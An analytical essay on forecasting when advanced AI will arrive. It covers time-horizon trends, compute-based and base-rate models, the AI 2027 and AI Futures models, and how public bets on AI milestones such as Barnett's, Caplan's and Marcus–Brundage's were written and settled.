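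Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the slope of the trend than in the horizon of any one model, because an error shared by all models hardly changes the slope. They varied the tasks, models, human times and statistical settings to see how much the forecast date for month-long tasks would move. But they attribute most of their uncertainty to possible future changes in the trend and to the difference between their tasks and real ones, which this exercise leaves out.

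When forecasting an effect on the world, the required horizon is the least certain of the three inputs. Nobody knows what horizon an AI needs before a company would rather lose its programmers than its AI. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% adds nine to eleven months on the 131-day trend, because 80% horizons are four to six times shorter. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon needed to automate coding from three years to one because Opus 4.6 impressed him. That change removes 1.6 doublings, or seven months. Forecasters have used both a one-month horizon at 50% success and a three-year horizon at 80% as thresholds for very capable AI, and these are about 7.5 doublings, or 2.7 years, apart.

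### From benchmark tasks to real work

A gap between benchmarks and real work can also be expressed in doublings. Naam's 33-fold gap between the 80% horizon implied by benchmarks and the one inside OpenAI is five doublings, or 22 months on the 131-day trend. Kwa and colleagues found a related gap when they gave outside contractors problems from METR's own software. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintain it, and the AI agents did about as well as the contractors' times predicted. A forecast of when AI will match experienced insiders therefore requires adding 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, or 10 to 18 months.

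These adjustments assume that the gap stays the same size. If it does, real work follows the same trend some years later, and even a 100-fold gap adds a delay of only 2.4 years. If the gap is growing, as Naam believes, real work has a longer doubling time, and the delay is longer the further away the forecast milestone is.

Kwa and colleagues looked for such a difference by scoring tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as scarce resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on them. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* notes that the average task scored only 3.2 out of 16 and none scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. The post compares AI abilities to manufactured goods, whose costs fall at different rates as production grows. Solar panels, for example,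 have become cheaper faster than wind turbines. Similar progress on tidy and slightly untidy tasks is therefore weak evidence about work that involves negotiation or unclear goals.

### How often the trend breaks

The crossing formula assumes that the doubling time will not change again. One way to drop this assumption is to treat trend breaks as random events with a constant hazard rate, the probability per year that a break happens. The rate is unknown, so the forecaster starts from a prior, a probability distribution over possible rates. A standard choice is the Jeffreys prior, which in this case works as if half a break had already happened before the record began. After k breaks in T years, the probability of at least one more within the next s years is

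1 − (T/(T + s))^(k + ½)

If a trend has broken once in four years, the chance of another break within two years is 1 − (4/6)^1.5, or about 46%. If it has broken twice in five years, the chance is 1 − (5/7)^2.5, or about 57%.

The right number of breaks to count depends on what the forecaster is tracking. Epoch AI reports that its index has risen in a straight line, at 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. On that measure there has been only one break in five years, which gives 40%. Counting a second break means including the faster pace that METR found at Anthropic from October 2025, which concerns only one company.

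These probabilities look more precise than they are. After one break in four years, the 90% range for the rate runs from one break every 23 years to about one a year. The chance of a break within two years is 8% at the lowest of these rates and 86% at the highest. With so little data, the choice of prior also matters a great deal. The 46% estimate rises to 56% if the forecaster treats all rates as equally likely beforehand, and falls to 33% with another common prior, proportional to one over the rate.

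The assumption that breaks occur at a constant rate is also doubtful. Some causes of breaks are partly foreseeable, such as a chip shortage or a new training method that companies have only begun to scale up. If AI is increasingly speeding up research, the rate may be rising. The record starts where Epoch AI's data happen to start, and it probably misses any break in the last few months because breaks take time to detect.

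The calculation also doesn't show whether a change in trend will be a speedup or a slowdown. Suppose horizons are doubling every 131 days and the pace changes halfway to the year-long task. Growth that is 1.95 times as fast, the size of the 2024 break, brings the date forward by eight months, while a slowdown by the same factor delays it by fifteen. A forecaster who considers the two equally likely should therefore have a longer tail of late dates than of early ones.

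### If compute grows more slowly

Some slowdowns are easier to foresee than trend breaks in general, because companies plan their spending years ahead. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models the time horizon as depending on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Algorithms improve through experiments, which also need compute. If the horizon is a power law of effective compute, its growth rate is proportional to that of compute, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves that of the horizon.

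One test of the power law compared larger and smaller models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share nearly the same algorithms. On a logarithmic scale, horizons rose with compute in roughly a straight line, with a similar slope in both families, although the line flattened somewhat at the top. A forecast based on OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows around 2028, then had the 50% horizon reaching a month in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, the delay was seven years. Higher thresholds are delayed more because more of the growth needed to reach a month falls in the slow period.

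The length of the delay depends on how far AI gets before the slowdown. The original forecast of 2029 assumed the long-run doubling time of about seven months. An alternative forecast could start from Opus 4.6's 12 hours and assume that growth halves at the start of 2028.

| Doubling time before 2028 | Month-long task | Year-long task |
|---|---|---|
| 131 days | June 2027 (no delay) | June 2029 (9 months later) |
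| 196 days | April 2028 (2 months later) | February 2032 (2 years later) |

If the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data is real, the delays are longer. Whitfill and colleagues found that when their model included diminishing returns, the projected delay in AI reaching week-long tasks was seven years instead of two.

The main weakness is the evidence that compute drives the trend. Horizons and compute both grew steadily from 2019 to 2025, but so did other things, including the number of researchers. Adding researchers to the model changes little, since halving compute growth then lowers horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. More seriously, the model implies that horizons speed up only when compute does, but METR found a speed-up at Anthropic without faster compute growth. Whitfill and colleagues also state that their model rules out a software-only feedback loop, in which AI improves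 algorithms quickly enough to accelerate progress without more hardware.

### Dates from brains and base rates

Before anyone had measured a time horizon, Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) used the same method of finding when a trend crosses a threshold, with compute in place of task length. Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative model using 2020 algorithms, and then estimated when a developer could afford that much, given falling hardware prices, rising budgets and better algorithms.

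Cotra estimated the requirement from comparisons with biology. If a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, it performs about 10²⁴ in a billion seconds, or roughly 30 years. Cotra's estimate for all the nervous systems in evolutionary history was about 10⁴¹. Other comparisons, which combined the size of the brain or the genome with the data needs of neural networks, gave figures in between. Cotra weighted all the comparisons by plausibility and arrived at a median date of about 2050.

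The two extremes differ by 17 powers of ten. Developers would reach them 68 years apart if their effective compute grew tenfold every four years, and 17 years apart if it grew tenfold every year. The range of dates therefore depended as much on the expected growth of effective compute as on the biological comparisons. Training GPT-4 has since used about 20 times the compute of a human lifetime, and the model has not transformed society. This counts against the simplest lifetime comparison, to which Cotra had given little weight.

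Davidson's *Report on Semi-informative Priors* (2021) set aside technical details altogether. It asked what someone should believe who knew only that researchers had been trying to build AGI since 1956 and had not succeeded. The calculation resembles the one for trend breaks. Davidson treated each year as a trial with an unknown chance of success. If the forecaster gives the first trial a probability of p, then after n failures the chance of success in the next m years is

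m / (n + m + 1/p − 1)

With p = 1/300, 64 years of failure and 16 years left until 2036, the probability is 16/379, or about 4%. Davidson also counted trials in units of research effort and compute, which gives higher probabilities because both have grown much faster than calendar time. His overall estimate was about 8% by 2036.

Impressive demonstrations are unlikely to skew this method's forecasts, because it doesn't use them as evidence. For the same reason, it misses trend breaks, and a forecaster who has watched horizons grow from seconds to hours has far more information than the method uses. It is more useful for setting a starting probability that later evidence can raise or lower.

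### The AI 2027 model and its critics

The timelines model published with *AI 2027* in April 2025 combined task length with feedback from AI research. It forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive, meaning an AI that could do the work of a company's best programmers faster and more cheaply. One version extended the trend in METR's time horizons until it reached a chosen requirement. The other estimated when AI would master a research benchmark, then added time for the remaining gaps between it and real work. In both, AI gradually sped up the research that improved it. The two versions had medians of 2027 and 2028.

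The scenario's date came before the model, however. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, co-author Eli Lifland says that 2027 was Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing. Kokotajlo felt that AI was already very good at most things other than long, multi-step tasks, and that developers mainly had to train it for those. The group made the timelines forecast late in the project, and Lifland describes it as mostly an explanation of their reasoning. The model's agreement with the scenario is therefore not independent support for either.

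In June 2025 the blogger titotal criticized the model in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, mainly for its "superexponential" option, in which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. titotal argued that the group had barely justified this curve, that it fitted earlier horizons poorly when run backwards, and that other curves could fit the same data and give very different dates. The model also predicted superhuman coders within a few years even from an absurdly short starting horizon, and a graph that members of the group had shared publicly did not show the curve the model used.

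Lifland agreed that several of the specific criticisms were right, and the group corrected the model, which moved its dates later. He still defended the accelerating curve in principle, arguing that someone who can manage a one-year project needs few new skills for a two-year project, whereas going from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks may take many. He also argued that an AI that could do everything people do would have no limit on task length, so the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. Finally, he said that people have to act on some view of timing, and that a rough explicit model is better than an unstated guess.

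Kwa and colleagues accept that AGI could technically have an infinite time horizon. This implies that growth must speed up at some point before AGI, but it doesn't show that the speed-up has begun or that 10% per doubling is the right amount, and the date depends on both.

### Why accelerating curves reach any target soon

If the next doubling takes time D and each one after it takes 10% less, then n doublings take

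D × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(n−1)) = 10D × (1 − 0.9^n)

This never exceeds 10D, however large n becomes. With a doubling time of 131 days, the horizon becomes infinite after 3.6 years, so it passes every target before then.

The next table compares this curve with ordinary exponential growth. It includes a starting horizon a thousand times too short and a target of a century's work.

| Start and target | Exponential growth | Each doubling 10% faster |
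|---|---|---|
| 12 hours to a month | 1.4 years | 1.2 years |
| 12 hours to a year | 2.6 years | 1.9 years |
| 12 hours to a century | 5.0 years | 2.8 years |
| 43 seconds to a month | 4.9 years | 2.7 years |
| 43 seconds to a year | 6.2 years | 3.0 years |
| 43 seconds to a century | 8.6 years | 3.3 years |

Under exponential growth, a thousandfold error in the starting horizon adds 3.6 years to every date. On the accelerating curve, it adds only 1.1 years to the date for a year-long task and half a year to the date for a century of work. This explains titotal's result with absurdly short starting horizons. It also means that if forecasts all use such a curve, their agreement despite different starting values and requirements is no sign of accuracy.

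The inputs that still matter are the current doubling time and the rate at which doublings shorten. Past horizons give a reasonable estimate of the doubling time but hardly any information about the rate of shortening, because a single break followed by steady growth looks much like gradual acceleration. The limit is 3.6 years if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, 7.2 years if it takes 5% less, and 18 years if it takes 2% less.

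### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project published a successor to the AI 2027 model. The new model relates time horizons to effective compute instead of calendar time, so slower growth in hardware makes the predicted dates later, and AI that speeds up research makes them earlier. It first estimates the arrival of the Automated Coder, an AI that a leading company would keep even if that meant losing its programmers. It then simulates what happens as AI takes over the rest of research.

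Its dates still depended heavily on the shape of the curve. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note by Thomas Kwa, reports that changing one of the model's 33 parameters, which sets whether horizons grow faster than exponentially, could move the predicted date of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa doubts that anyone can estimate this parameter, because time horizon is too loosely defined.

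The crossing formula helps to show what the larger model adds. In early 2026, Kokotajlo shortened the required horizon and reduced his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was perhaps 2.4 hours, a fifth of its 50% horizon. Plain exponential growth from there would reach Kokotajlo's old requirement in April 2031 and his new one in May 2029. His actual median after the update was mid-2028, about a year earlier than the second date. Most of that difference presumably comes from accelerating growth and from AI's help with research.

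In August 2026, the AI Futures Project acknowledged "huge weaknesses" in its reliance on time horizons. It was unclear what horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would. The group added two alternative methods, one of which projects the leading AI company's revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The other, which the group prefers, projects coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies.

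An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so the group's simple version assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. If U₀ is the present uplift and U* is the uplift at which AI counts as an Automated Coder, the crossing formula becomes

t* = t₀ + D × log₂((U* − 1)/(U₀ − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months. Reaching the required uplift takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of about May 2028. The next table changes one input at a time, using other values that the update mentions.

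| Inputs | Months until Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's estimates | 21 |
| Present uplift of 1.04 | 44 |
| Present uplift of 4 | 13 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 |
| Required uplift of 32 | 25 |

This method's main advantage is that the required uplift matters much less than the required horizon did. Its drawback is that the starting value is very hard to measure. The estimate of 1.04 is the bottom of a range from a METR study. METR thinks the study's results were biased downward because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The estimate of 4 comes from a survey of Anthropic employees.

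The growth rate is equally uncertain. Anthropic's surveys showed uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about two months. The group lengthened this to 3.5 months because the later survey was about an unusually strong model, and Kokotajlo lengthened it again in deference to other researchers. But the first figure is a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the second is a geometric mean, so part of the increase may come from comparing different statistics.

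The three methods gave similar dates, which surprised the group and made its members somewhat more confident. But the same people chose the inputs to all three. They acknowledge they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their views, and Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his own uplift parameters. The agreement shows that the group's beliefs about horizons, revenue and uplift are consistent with one another. It would be stronger evidence if separate teams had estimated the inputs without knowing the dates they implied.

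Members also adjust the model's output by hand. With Brendan Halstead's parameters, the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead, a third member of the group, lowered these to 60% and 80%, partly to allow for unknown obstacles. Lifland also allows for later dates because he now thinks his own median for a superhuman coder, 2030, was a better estimate than the earlier model's, December 2028. All the group's dates now assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, so they would be later if governments or companies slowed it down.

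### A model without accelerating horizons

Kwa's research note tests how much of the early forecast survives without the disputed curve. His model has eight parameters and makes no use of time horizons:

S′ = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f = σ(v × (ln(C × S) − ln E))

S is the efficiency of AI software and S′ is its rate of improvement. L is the amount of human research labour, C is compute, and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. E is the effective compute at which that share reaches half, and σ is the S-shaped function used for benchmark scores. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and compute contribute, and β sets how quickly improvements become harder to find.

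The model represents feedback with the term L/(1 − f), where L is human labour and f is the share of tasks AI can do. When AI can do half the tasks, people concentrate on the other half, and each remaining task gets twice as much human labour. At 99%, each gets 100 times as much. To be conservative, Kwa assumes that f never reaches 100%, so people remain a bottleneck.

The date depends mainly on v, which sets how quickly more effective compute turns into more automation. Going from 50% to 99% automation requires effective compute to rise by a factor of 99^(1/v). Kwa puts 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2, so the factor is between about 1,000 and 240 million. Kwa assumes that compute is growing 2.6-fold a year and software efficiency 5-fold, which makes effective compute grow 13-fold a year. If that pace held, the increase would take between 2.7 and 7.5 years. The full model also includes the feedback,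 which shortens the time, and slower growth in compute after 2029, which lengthens it. Its median date for 99% automation is 2032.

Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will put superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. In his simulations, a later date required both slow automation and steeply diminishing returns to research. This suggests that a forecast of the early 2030s depends less on accelerating horizons than the dispute over AI 2027 implied. The conclusion depends on parameter ranges that Kwa calls educated guesses, and he spent only about 15 hours building the model and writing it up. He would like to test it on data from before 2026 but thinks he probably can't, because AI automated so little research before 2025 that the effect he is modelling barely existed.

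## How bets on AI dates are written and settled

Kwa doubts that he can test his model on past data, and most forecast dates for advanced AI are still years away. A bet gives people a way to check such a forecast. Two people who disagree write down an event, a deadline, the data that will settle the bet, an arbiter for disputes, the odds, and how the loser will pay. Any of these parts can go wrong. A bettor can be right about AI and lose because of a badly chosen benchmark, or win on a detail that neither side cared about.

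### A bet on explosive growth

On 14 August 2026, the economist Benjamin Moll proposed a bet on whether AI would soon cause explosive economic growth. Within two days, he and Andrew Ho had agreed terms on X with the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the fast-growth side wins if US real GDP per person, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, is at least 15% above the highest figure for any quarter at least a year earlier. US GDP per person normally grows by about 2% a year.

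Measuring from the peak matters after a recession. Suppose GDP per person falls from 100 to 85, then recovers to 98 a year later. That is 15.3% growth in a year, but GDP per person is still below its peak of 100, so the fast-growth side has not won. Most of the other clauses also deal with ways to win or lose for the wrong reason.

| Clause | Problem it prevents |
|---|---|
| Growth counts only above the previous peak | A rebound from a recession wins the bet |
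| One official, inflation-adjusted data series decides | Each side cites the figures that suit it |
| The population includes only humans | Statisticians start counting AI systems as people, which lowers GDP per person |
| Any quarter can qualify | A surge from one summer to the next is split between two calendar years |
| If growth is between 14.5% and 15.5%, the third official estimate decides | An error in an early estimate settles a close call |
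| Later revisions do not reopen the bet | The winner may have to return the money years later |
| Payments rise with consumer prices | Inflation wipes out the winnings |

Moll posted the clause about the peak, and MacAskill posted the one about counting only humans. Each clause protects the side that proposed it, which is a good reason to let both sides draft the terms.

The parties will choose a neutral arbiter only if they need one, and by then each side may know which candidates would favour it. They have put no money aside, so for more than seven years payment depends on their reputations. The winning condition also doesn't mention AI as a cause, so growth of 15% from any source would count. AI that transformed science or warfare without raising measured GDP would not meet the condition.

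### What odds of 4:1 imply

The fast-growth side risks $60,000 to win $240,000, or $1 to win $4. If the probability of explosive growth is p, the expected gain on each dollar risked is 4p and the expected loss is 1 − p. These are equal when p is 20%. Someone who thinks the probability is higher should take the fast-growth side, and someone who thinks it is lower should take the other.

This assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the bettor whoever wins. But someone with investments might be much richer after explosive growth, and an extra dollar matters less to a rich person. A common assumption is that a dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich. If explosive growth doubles the bettor's wealth, the $4 of winnings are worth as much as $2 would be otherwise, and the bet breaks even when 2p = 1 − p, or p = 33%. If v is the value of a dollar after explosive growth relative to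 its value otherwise, the break-even probability is 1/(1 + 4v).

| Value of a dollar after fast growth | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| Twice as much | 11% |
| The same | 20% |
| Half as much | 33% |
| A quarter as much | 50% |

The same adjustment applies to Moll and Ho. If money is worth half as much to them after explosive growth, losing $4 then is like losing $2 now, so they should accept the bet if they put the probability of explosive growth below 33%. If all five bettors value money this way, the bet shows only that their estimates fall on either side of 33%, not that any of them thinks 20% is about right.

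MacAskill's case is different because his $40,000 would go to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks. The charity might need money more than ever during explosive growth, or the money might arrive too late to help.

### Seven milestones and an early concession

In April 2022, a post on the forum LessWrong claimed a more than 30% chance that AI would reach extremely dangerous capabilities within three to seven years. Barnett and Besiroglu responded in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* with a wager of up to $1,000. They listed seven milestones and offered to bet that no more than one would happen before 2026, at even odds, or before 2030, at 3:1 odds in their own favour. Two people accepted. By the end of 2022, Barnett thought he had chosen most of the milestones badly.

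| Milestone | Barnett's later view |
|---|---|
| Over 80% in every subject of the MMLU exam | The trend pointed to over 90% within a few years |
| A training run using 10³⁰ FLOP, or hardware costing $1 billion at cloud prices | Growth in compute would reach this in time |
| Over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems need only routine methods |
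| Over 80% of the hardest APPS programming problems solved with one answer each | Incorrect programs could pass the tests |
| A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Probably easier than he had thought |
| A robot that reliably washes dishes and puts them away at nearly human speed | Still a good choice |
| Fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles by Tesla's self-driving system | Many people drive further than that in a lifetime |

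The compute milestone could be met with either 10³⁰ FLOP of training compute or $1 billion of hardware, and the hardware condition was far closer to being met. 10³⁰ FLOP was almost 16 doublings above GPT-4's training compute, so at one doubling every six months, developers would reach it around the end of 2030. Readers disagreed about what the hardware condition meant. One thought that a developer with a large enough supercomputer would qualify, but Barnett replied that the hardware had to be for training a single model.

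Requiring only two milestones out of seven also made the bet easier to lose than it looked. Suppose each milestone had a 30% chance. The chance of at least two would be 67% if they were independent, but only 30% if they always happened together. The true figure was probably in between, because better AI makes several milestones more likely at once.

The odds also caused confusion. People who took the 2030 version risked $3 to win $1, so they needed to be at least 75% sure of winning. A commenter objected that someone could agree with the original post's 30% and still refuse the bet. Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu answered that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so anyone who believed the post should give them a probability much higher than 30%. That is reasonable, but the probability could still be below 75%, so refusing the bet was weak evidence of insincerity. Another commenter read the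 odds backwards, as a bet against a probability above 25%. One taker avoided the problem by stating that he would either receive $1,000 or pay $3,000.

Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4 and almost three years before the first deadline. He did not think he had lost yet. For example, GPT-4 averaged 86.4% on MMLU, but he doubted that it exceeded 80% in all 57 subjects. He explained in a comment on *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, a market on the prediction site Manifold, that his timelines had been too long and he had not noticed that, given existing trends, he would lose unless progress slowed a lot. Besiroglu had offered the same terms but waited until 23 December to concede.

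Later results suggest that Barnett was right to expect a loss. In September 2024, OpenAI reported that its o1 model solved about 95% of a 500-problem sample from MATH. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported gold-medal scores at the Mathematical Olympiad. These results probably met two of the bet's milestones before 2026. A strict judge might have hesitated to count the MATH result, because it covered only a sample and because the terms excluded models trained on any of the test questions, a condition that outsiders can rarely check.

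The MMLU milestone may have been impossible to reach. Lee reports that about 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors. If enough of these errors are in one subject, a model that knows every correct answer could still score below 80% in that subject. Barnett and Besiroglu avoided arguments about such details by conceding, but as a result no judge ruled on them.

### Exams, pictures and a trip to Philadelphia

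Barnett had meanwhile made another bet, this time on fast progress, with the economist Bryan Caplan. ChatGPT had just earned a D on Caplan's labour economics exam, and Caplan believed that at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise. Under the terms in Caplan's *AI Bet!*, Barnett wins if an AI of his choice gets an A on at least five of Caplan's six most recent midterm exams by 30 January 2029. Barnett paid the $500 stake in advance.

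Caplan grades the answers himself, although he is one of the bettors. Barnett can therefore appeal to another economist, Alex Tabarrok, who can throw out an unfair exam and replace it with an older one. If Tabarrok throws out more than four exams, the bet is cancelled and Barnett gets his money back. The terms also cover death or incapacity, in which case Caplan's heirs keep the $500.

Three months later, GPT-4 scored 73 out of 100 on the exam that ChatGPT had nearly failed, earning an A and what would have been the fourth-highest score in the class. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan writes that he had expected a C that year and a B in three years. He did not concede, because he still gave himself a 10–15% chance of winning by luck. If results on the six exams are independent, a 90% chance of an A on each would give the AI an 89% chance of at least five As. Caplan's estimate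 therefore implies that he expected whichever AI Barnett eventually chose to get an A about nine times in ten.

Caplan first suspected that GPT-4 had trained on his blog post about the exam, although friends assured him that it had not. His autumn 2023 midterm in another course was a better test because it was new. According to *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, the model scored 74 out of 90 on it, where 50 was enough for an A. By February 2025, traders on Manifold gave Caplan a 7% chance of winning the bet.

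In June 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander bet a commenter $100 that image generators would soon be able to follow complicated instructions. The test used five prompts, such as an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick. Alexander would win if, by June 2025, one model got every detail right for at least three of the prompts, with ten attempts at each. If the two disagreed about the result, Gwern would decide.

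Alexander declared victory after three months. *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* describes how readers objected and a data-labelling company offered to check. Its graders accepted only one of the five prompts. They thought, for instance, that the bell on a llama's tail looked more like a globe and that a red basketball was too orange. In January 2024, a newer model got two right. Prediction-market users had given a 62% chance that the graders would award Alexander the win by then, and some were furious. By June 2025, a model had got all five right. Gwern accepted the result, although he had to excuse the colour of the basketball because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

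Alexander was right about the technology and the three-year deadline, but he first claimed to have won too early. Judges needed two more rounds of images to see how far the early models were from following instructions reliably. If he and his opponent had settled in September 2022, they would have recorded a correct forecast based on a mistaken judgment of what the models could do.

A much older bet, from 2010, was about self-driving cars. The journalist Ryan Avent thought his infant daughter would never need to learn to drive. Lee (2010), in *A Bet*, offered to bet him $500 that on her sixteenth birthday in 2026, a person without a licence would still be unable to get into a car in Washington, fall asleep and wake up in Philadelphia. The car had to be commercially available and drive without anyone guiding it from inside or remotely. A friend agreed to judge. He added that the sleeping requirement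 would be dropped if drugs or implants had made sleep impossible by then.

Timothy Lee expected engineers to need at least a decade to make self-driving cars as safe as human drivers. He thought politicians and regulators would start to seriously consider the cars only after that, so the legal delay would be added to the technical one. He also expected lawsuits against manufacturers to be a serious obstacle.

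The bet came due in March 2026 and Lee won. By then Waymo was selling driverless taxi rides in several American cities, and passengers could sleep during the ride and didn't need a licence. But no company offered the journey to Philadelphia. Avent was mostly right about the technology but wrong about how widely companies would offer it by the deadline. Commenters in 2010 had guessed that the route, or whether the passenger could nap, might decide the bet. If a company had offered the trip, the judge might have had to rule on whether remote staff are guiding a car when they advise it in situations its software can't interpret.

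In *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet*, the programmer Jeff Atwood describes a similar wager that is still open. He has bet John Carmack, another programmer, $10,000 for charity that fully self-driving cars will not be commercially available in major cities by 1 January 2030. The cars must meet level 5 of an industry standard, which means driving in all conditions, so a taxi service that works only within a mapped area would not count.

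### Two open bets with hard criteria

On 30 December 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, bet on whether AI could do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. As Marcus and Brundage explain in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they left out robotics. The AI must:

- understand new films, and new novels
- write accurate obituaries, and legal briefs without invented cases
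- learn almost any new video game within hours
- write more than 10,000 lines of code without bugs
- write Pulitzer-calibre books, write Oscar-calibre screenplays, and make Nobel-calibre discoveries
- turn written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

Brundage can miss only two tasks, so he needs at least one of the three that demand prize-winning work. Those three are also the hardest to judge, because Nobel committees often wait decades to recognise a discovery.

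Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice if he loses, and Marcus will give $2,000 if Brundage wins. Both have promised to donate their own amounts whatever happens, so the result decides only who chooses the charity for the loser's donation. Someone offering these odds should normally be at least 91% sure of winning, but Brundage's stake is smaller than it looks, so the odds are weaker evidence of what he believes.

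A panel of judges will decide whether a system could do each task with about $1 million of compute and ten person-weeks of effort. This rule lets Brundage win even if no company has tried a task, but the judges must then estimate whether a system would have succeeded. The bettors have already had to clarify two tasks. Obituaries must now match those in the New York Times, and the AI must correctly convert all 20 papers in the mathematics test, which come from different fields.

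The bet is still open, and the judges may take months after the deadline to decide. Shortly after the bet began, Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance. *2025 in AI predictions* records Marcus's forecast that no single system would manage more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025.

In *Bet 1* (Kapor, 2002), Mitchell Kapor bets Ray Kurzweil that no computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. The loser will pay $20,000 to a foundation the winner chooses. In the test, judges exchange text messages with a computer and with people and try to tell which is which. The rules, quoted in *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, require each of three judges to interview the computer and three people for two hours apiece, a total of 24 hours.

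These rules proved useful in 2014, when some people claimed that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. Daily Dot reports that its conversations apparently lasted only five minutes each. Kurzweil, who stood to gain from a pass, rejected the claim and complained about premature announcements.

As of October 2025, forecasters on Metaculus gave an 85% chance that an AI would pass this version before 2030 (Barnett, 2020, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*). The figure on Manifold had been 63% in February 2025. Some of the remaining doubt may be about whether the test will take place, rather than whether an AI could pass it. Someone has to organise it, and a developer has to supply a system that pretends to be human for two hours with each judge. Without both, Kapor could win even if a suitable AI exists.

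### When a criterion misses the capability

After Barnett conceded the bet, one reader argued that he should now accept the original post's forecast of dangerous AI between 2025 and 2029. Barnett disagreed. Over two years, his median date had moved from about 2030 to 2025 for an AI that does very well on college exams, and from about 2070 to 2047 for AI that radically transforms the human condition. The bet he lost was about benchmarks, and he thought there was a huge gap between doing well on benchmarks and reshaping the economy. This distinction is fair, but it also means that if he had won, the result would not have shown much about transformative AI.

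Some criteria fail because the test is faulty. The APPS milestone, for example, would have counted programs that pass its test cases without being correct. A criterion can also fail because people stop using the test. Lee notes that AI companies have largely stopped reporting MMLU scores, so someone may now have to run that exam just to settle a bet on it. Revisions to a test matter too. When METR replaced its task set, GPT-5's time horizon rose past three hours, which would have changed the result of a bet on that threshold.

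The test set-up can matter even more than the version. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of interactive puzzles, all of which humans can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives two scores from the same day: 62.7% with the foundation's standard software, and 99.9% with software that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. The foundation treats the lower score as the one for comparing models.

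Suppose two people had bet on whether any AI would score 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026. Both could now claim to have won, because Astra's score depends on the set-up. There is a good case for using the higher score to judge what a customer can do with Astra, and the lower one to compare models. The bettors should have named the set-up in advance.

Question writers often combine several tests so that a system is less likely to meet the criterion by accident. Metaculus asks when a single system will first meet four conditions for "weakly general" AI: passing a certain type of Turing test, resolving ambiguous pronouns, doing well on the mathematics section of the SAT (an American college admission test), and exploring all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after limited practice. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the Turing test is the hardest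 of the four because it is the only one in which someone actively tries to expose the machine.

In February 2026, the business professor Ethan Mollick wrote that AI had met every condition except the Atari game, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). But he counted GPT-4.5 as passing the Turing test, GPT-3 the pronoun test and GPT-4 the SAT, whereas the question requires one system to meet every condition. A newer model could probably pass all three, but someone still has to show it. The Atari game may also remain unplayed because companies have little interest in a task that wouldn't earn them much.

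Requiring one system to meet every condition doesn't guarantee generality either. *None of these indicators actually imply that the “AGI” meeting them would* points out that a developer could train a language model specifically for these few tasks. That model would meet them all and might be worse at everything else.

Metaculus has a second, stricter question about "general AI", which requires a system to pass a longer Turing test and assemble a model car. The system must also average 90% on MMLU, where errors in the questions limit an honest score to about 93%, and score 90% on APPS, which has faulty tests. These criteria could therefore exclude a general system or admit one that isn't general. Traders on Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* put the chance that the system that meets the criteria won't deserve to be called AGI at 76%, although there were only seven of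 them.

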